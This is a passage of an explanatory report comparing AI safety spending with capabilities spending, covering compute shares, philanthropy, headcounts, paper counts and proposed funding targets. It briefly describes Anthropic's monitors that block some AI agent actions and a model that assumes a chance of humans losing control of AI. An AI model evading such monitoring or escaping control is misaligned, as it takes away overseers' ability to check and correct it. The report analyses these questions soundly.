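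The share also depends on what Anthropic counted as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard definition of capabilities work. They want to limit the compute that companies spend on capabilities, so they look for a definition that companies can't evade by relabeling their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work. Using their definition would lower the safety share a company reports. Proposals for minimum safety shares, such as one from the AI Futures Project that Gan (2026) describes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, would need to settle on a definition first.

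A company's safety share could depend heavily on whether monitoring counts as safety work. In August 2026 Anthropic's systems analyzed more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them go to human reviewers. If monitoring added 20% to all of a company's research compute, as it might on the broadest reading of OpenAI's figure, it would take up a sixth of the new total, nearly three times Anthropic's entire 6% safety share. Either the two companies devote very different shares of compute to monitoring, or OpenAI's 20% applies to only part of its compute, or Anthropic's 6% leaves out much of this work.

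IT之家 also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute doesn't directly measure the company's overall effort. This is a fair point about much of the field, since a researcher who studies how a small model represents deception may need years of thought but very few chips. A company could employ hundreds of such researchers without raising the 6% much.

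The caveat is weaker for research that AI does itself, which is what the Superalignment team had in mind. By Anthropic's count, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Such research uses chips in place of people's time. If safety research makes the same shift, its share of compute will become a better measure of effort, and a low share will be harder to justify.

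### Staff and money

Headcounts would help fill the gap that compute figures leave, but they also depend on how safety work is defined. The Superalignment team had 25 people in May 2024, but they were only some of OpenAI's safety staff, and the figure is too old to describe the company now. Tech Brew, summarizing the New Yorker, reports that OpenAI has since closed most of its safety teams. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, but it makes it harder to count the people doing it. OpenAI reassigned the Superalignment researchers rather than dismissing them.

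Anthropic's legal structure gives safety more formal protection. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. None of this sets a minimum safety budget, and a board could meet its duty by giving safety 6% of R&D compute or 30%.

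In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the company's filing understates the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. This may be partly because a company selling shares has a reason to sound like a normal business. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

Anthropic's safety work is limited by compute more than by cash. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. It has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute, and he expects it to need more. A chip can't train the next model or serve a paying customer while it runs a safety experiment, so giving safety a larger share of compute would leave less for training or for customers.

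## How large is the gap, how much would be enough, and could the field use it?

Going by Manifund's table of funders, philanthropists gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure that year, so the safety-to-capabilities ratio was about 1 to 720. For 2026, expected giving of $1.85 billion and planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion give roughly 1 to 400. Other measures of capabilities spending give very different ratios:

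| Year | Safety | Compared with | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Philanthropy, $566M | Corporate investment in AI, $582B | 1 to 1,030 |
| 2025 | Philanthropy, $566M | Capital expenditure of four companies, $410B | 1 to 720 |
| 2025 | Philanthropy, $566M | R&D compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, $12.4B | 1 to 22 |
| 2026 | Philanthropy, $1.85B (expected) | Capital expenditure of four companies, $725B (planned) | 1 to 400 |
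| One week in July 2026 | 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute | The other 94% | 1 to 16 |

The ratio of giving to capital expenditure narrowed in 2026 because giving more than tripled while capital expenditure rose by 77%. Even on the more cautious estimate of $1.48 billion in giving, the ratio narrowed to about 1 to 490. But the difference in dollars grew from about $409 billion to $723 billion.

This ratio is useful for comparing outside funding for safety with the scale of the whole industry. It poorly reflects how AI companies divide their own effort, because it leaves out their safety work and includes chips used to select advertisements. Adding just Anthropic's safety compute, worth roughly $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, would narrow the 2026 ratio to between 1 to 220 and 1 to 250.

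Anthropic's ratio of 1 to 16 is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether safety research is keeping up. But it covers only one week at one company, which probably does more safety work than most.

If other companies published how they use their compute, outsiders could calculate the same ratio for them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a made-up example of such a disclosure. Capabilities R&D takes 64% of compute, serving customers takes 19%, and serving customers in ways that also feed back into training takes 2%. R&D that does little to advance capabilities takes 4%, classifiers that check for misuse take another 4%, and 7% sits idle. The ratio of R&D that does little to advance capabilities to capabilities R&D is again 1 to 16, but counting the misuse classifiers as safety would make it 1 to 8. Like Westover and Sheffield, Dean and Larsen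 count compute as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities.

### Counting people and papers

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organizations, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures come from adding up estimated staff at about 115 organizations. They are probably too low, because they include only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, and they leave out academics who study safety in labs without the word in their names. But they also include some people at institutes that work on AI ethics more generally. The count predates the funding boom of 2026, so the field is surely larger now.

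People working on AI capabilities are harder to count. CSET (2026), a research center at Georgetown University, identified about 1.6 million US job postings for AI developers since 2010. If one posting in ten corresponds to someone doing such a job today, the US alone has 160,000 AI developers, or about 270 for each technical safety worker in the world. The one in ten is a guess, and many of these developers probably adapt existing models for ordinary businesses, so the ratio is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

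Papers are easier to count than people. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a machine learning model to find safety articles in a very large collection of academic work. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, which is about 2% of AI research, or roughly 1 safety article for every 49 others. ETO uses a very broad definition of safety, and its model sometimes flags unrelated articles. The count also leaves out work published only in Chinese. This omission may matter more over time, since ETO's *AI safety* reports that English-language safety articles from Chinese organizations grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American ones.

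Safety's share of papers is higher at the leading conferences and is rising fast. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at three big machine learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on ten conferences and found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The latest shares are equivalent to about one safety paper for every 11 other papers in the first study and every 15 in the second. Both studies define safety more narrowly than ETO does, so their higher shares probably come from the choice of conferences and from including years after 2023, when safety's share jumped.

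Safety's share of papers still depends heavily on how safety is defined. Silva classifies research on discrimination and privacy as ethics. Under that classification, 78% of ethics papers mention direct harms to society, compared with only 11% of safety papers. Silva objects to leaving such harms out of safety. Including them would raise safety's share but make the figure less relevant to catastrophic risk.

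Papers are also a weak measure of effort. AI companies keep much of their capabilities research secret, which makes safety's share of published work look larger than its share of all work. Some expensive safety research barely appears at conferences. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three machine learning conferences are about control, Redwood Research's specialty, although Coefficient Giving is giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years. Most of the growth has come from outside the organizations that safety donors support. In 2019, 5 of 9 safety papers involved a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

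### A third of R&D, or 1% of GDP

The best-known target for safety spending is a third of AI R&D budgets. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors proposed it as a minimum for big technology companies and public funders in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). Their broad definition of safety includes making AI systems honest, robust and easier to understand, reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities, and helping society withstand harm from AI.

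Spending a third on safety would mean a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 1 to 2. If the target applied to compute, Anthropic would have to raise its safety share more than fivefold, which would cost roughly $5 billion to $8 billion a year at its 2026 rate of spending. The target isn't based on an estimate of how much risk the money would remove. It works better as a statement of priorities than as a budget, and a company could get part of the way there by relabeling reliability work it already does as safety.

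The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the risk instead. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, summarizes his 2025 paper on the subject. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) The calculation goes roughly like this:

- US policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million.
- Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head.
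- Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person a year, or about 6% of GDP.

This is the most it would be worth paying to eliminate a 1% risk. The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured. Jones tries many assumptions and arrives at 1 to 8% of GDP a year. The lower end is about $290 billion a year for the US. These estimates exclude any benefit to future generations or people in other countries.

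A rough calculation makes the result more plausible. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending $290 billion in a year is worthwhile if it prevents 29,000 expected deaths. For a population of 340 million, that means cutting each person's risk of dying by about 1 in 12,000. For someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the spending would be worthwhile if it removed a little less than a hundredth of that risk.

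The $10 million figure is what Americans will pay to avoid a death, not an estimate of what AI safety work costs per life saved. One commenter on the summary objects that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less. That objection matters for a donor choosing between charities, but Jones is asking what a government should do for its own citizens, and governments already turn down cheap ways of saving lives abroad.

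A stronger objection is that the money might not buy much safety. $290 billion spread over the 1,100 people in the 2025 count would be more than $260 million each. The calculation supports spending a lot more if there are useful things to spend it on, so it doesn't show how quickly to increase the budget.

Impatient_Longtermist puts global AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. Jones's lower figure is about 3,000 times that, but this comparison is now out of date. Jones's lower figure is about 160 times Manifund's estimate of safety spending for 2026.

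### Minimum shares of compute

In 2026 several groups proposed ways for governments to slow frontier AI development, and some of these proposals would set a minimum share of compute for safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as an example, that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. This would leave at most 5% for capabilities, so safety research would get at least five times as much compute as capabilities.

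A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capabilities would then pay the full cost while its competitors shared the benefit. However, companies may keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The proposed minimum would therefore start at about 5% and rise only if the arrangement produces safety progress without too much capabilities progress.

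The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on the risk each company creates, if independent assessors could measure it well, to a fixed share of compute, which slows progress mostly in the early stages, when the danger is lower. The think tank IFP proposes that once automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, policy should encourage companies to move resources from that research into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

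Gan asks where extra safety compute should come from. His model follows one company for 18 months, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Gan assumes a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI if the company keeps those shares. He takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating it from data.

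If the extra compute comes from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers lose out too, because they wait longer for better models and for capability research to end and free up its compute.

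Whether it is better to take the compute from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers could use on that day. If they could use everything except the 5% reserved for safety, they would lose a lot from delay, and it would be better to take the compute from them now. If they couldn't use more than their existing 45%, they would lose little, and it would be better to take it from capability research. In Gan's baseline, the two options are equally good if customers could use 63.5%.

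If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, the company can raise the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to about 15%, which cuts the risk from 75% to 58%. Starting with more than a third of its compute in safety and tapering off cuts the risk to 51% for the same loss of service, because early safety knowledge protects against everything that comes later and customers lose less when the models are still weak.

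The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, the compute should come from research however much customers could use, because a small cut would then cause little delay. Anthropic may be above that threshold. Its registration statement implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use as well as research.

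Gan's risk figures depend on the danger ending once the 18 months of progress are complete. When he lets the danger continue, a constant safety share that takes the same amount from customers leaves the risk above 99%. His model is therefore more useful for deciding where safety compute should come from than how much would be enough.

### Is the limit money or people?

A field is funding-constrained if more money would produce more good work, and talent-constrained if it first needs more people who can do that work. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact.

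Very few people decide where the money goes. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate. (Manifund's figure of 75 for Coefficient Giving alone includes support staff.) At the level of giving expected for 2026, each would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million. Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years and regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. He was trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving was also recruiting, so both had a reason to stress the shortage. But his account is specific and fits Coefficient Giving's decision to simplify its approval process.

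Applicants cannot tell a shortage of grantmakers from a shortage of money. Grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed under Manifund, gave out $1 million in a round that closed in July 2026. It funded 33 of 581 applications, which is about 6% of the total and 7.5% of the 438 left after screening. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 of those got nothing from the round. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding those 58 would have cost less than $1.8 million, or about 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving committed in August.

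This is good evidence that some small projects were short of money, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. An endorsement doesn't prove that a project would succeed, and some applicants may have found money elsewhere, for instance through Lightcone Commons, which imports applications from grantmaking.ai. Small grants had also become unusually scarce in 2025, when the Long-Term Future Fund made 20 grants, down from 100 to 200 a year through 2024. In 2026, BlueDot has made about 1,250 small grants for AI safety and biosecurity, averaging a little over $7,000 each.

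The field is mostly short of experienced people. Research fellowships in AI safety expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people working in the field in 2025. Many of these graduates need supervision, and there aren't enough senior researchers to provide it. Organizations also struggle to find people who can run operations or start something new. Money can help, but slowly. Hazell gives the example of MATS, a training program that began in 2019 with a $250,000 grant. Its cohorts have grown from five fellows to around 100, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS is one of the big successes, so the average grant surely does less.

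*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates how much money the field could absorb. Its model includes two new sources of money, the OpenAI Foundation and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. In the model's base case, the money available for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, of which the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion. About $20 billion accumulates unspent by 2032, and the field catches up in 2033.

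The model's starting point looks too low. Its figure for 2025 funding is $220 million, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year. Chuzeville uses a strict definition of AI safety, which may explain part of the difference. Still, Manifund's estimate for 2026 is twice the model's estimate of what the field can use in 2028.

In the model, usable funding grows 4.2-fold between 2025 and 2028. If the same growth is applied to the corrected baseline, Manifund's $566 million, the field could use about $2.4 billion in 2028, which is still only about a third of the new money. The new money may also arrive later or be less than expected, since it depends on company valuations and on how much the donors choose to give to safety.

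Chuzeville's estimate of how much the field can use well may still be right despite the large commitments of 2026, which show only that funders approved plans. Some of the money may just pay more for the same work. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more compute and higher salaries to compete for top talent. Higher salaries are worth paying if they bring in good researchers who would otherwise work on capabilities, but they add little if safety groups mainly hire from one another. To tell the difference, funders would need to check what each grant produced and whether AI companies or governments used it.

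AI companies could expand safety research faster than foundations can, because they already have the compute and some of the senior staff. Anthropic could double its safety share to 12% of R&D compute without waiting for a grant. In Gan's model, that would speed up safety researchers' learning by only about a fifth, because he assumes that half of what they learn needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. The gain could be much larger if AI systems become able to do most safety research.
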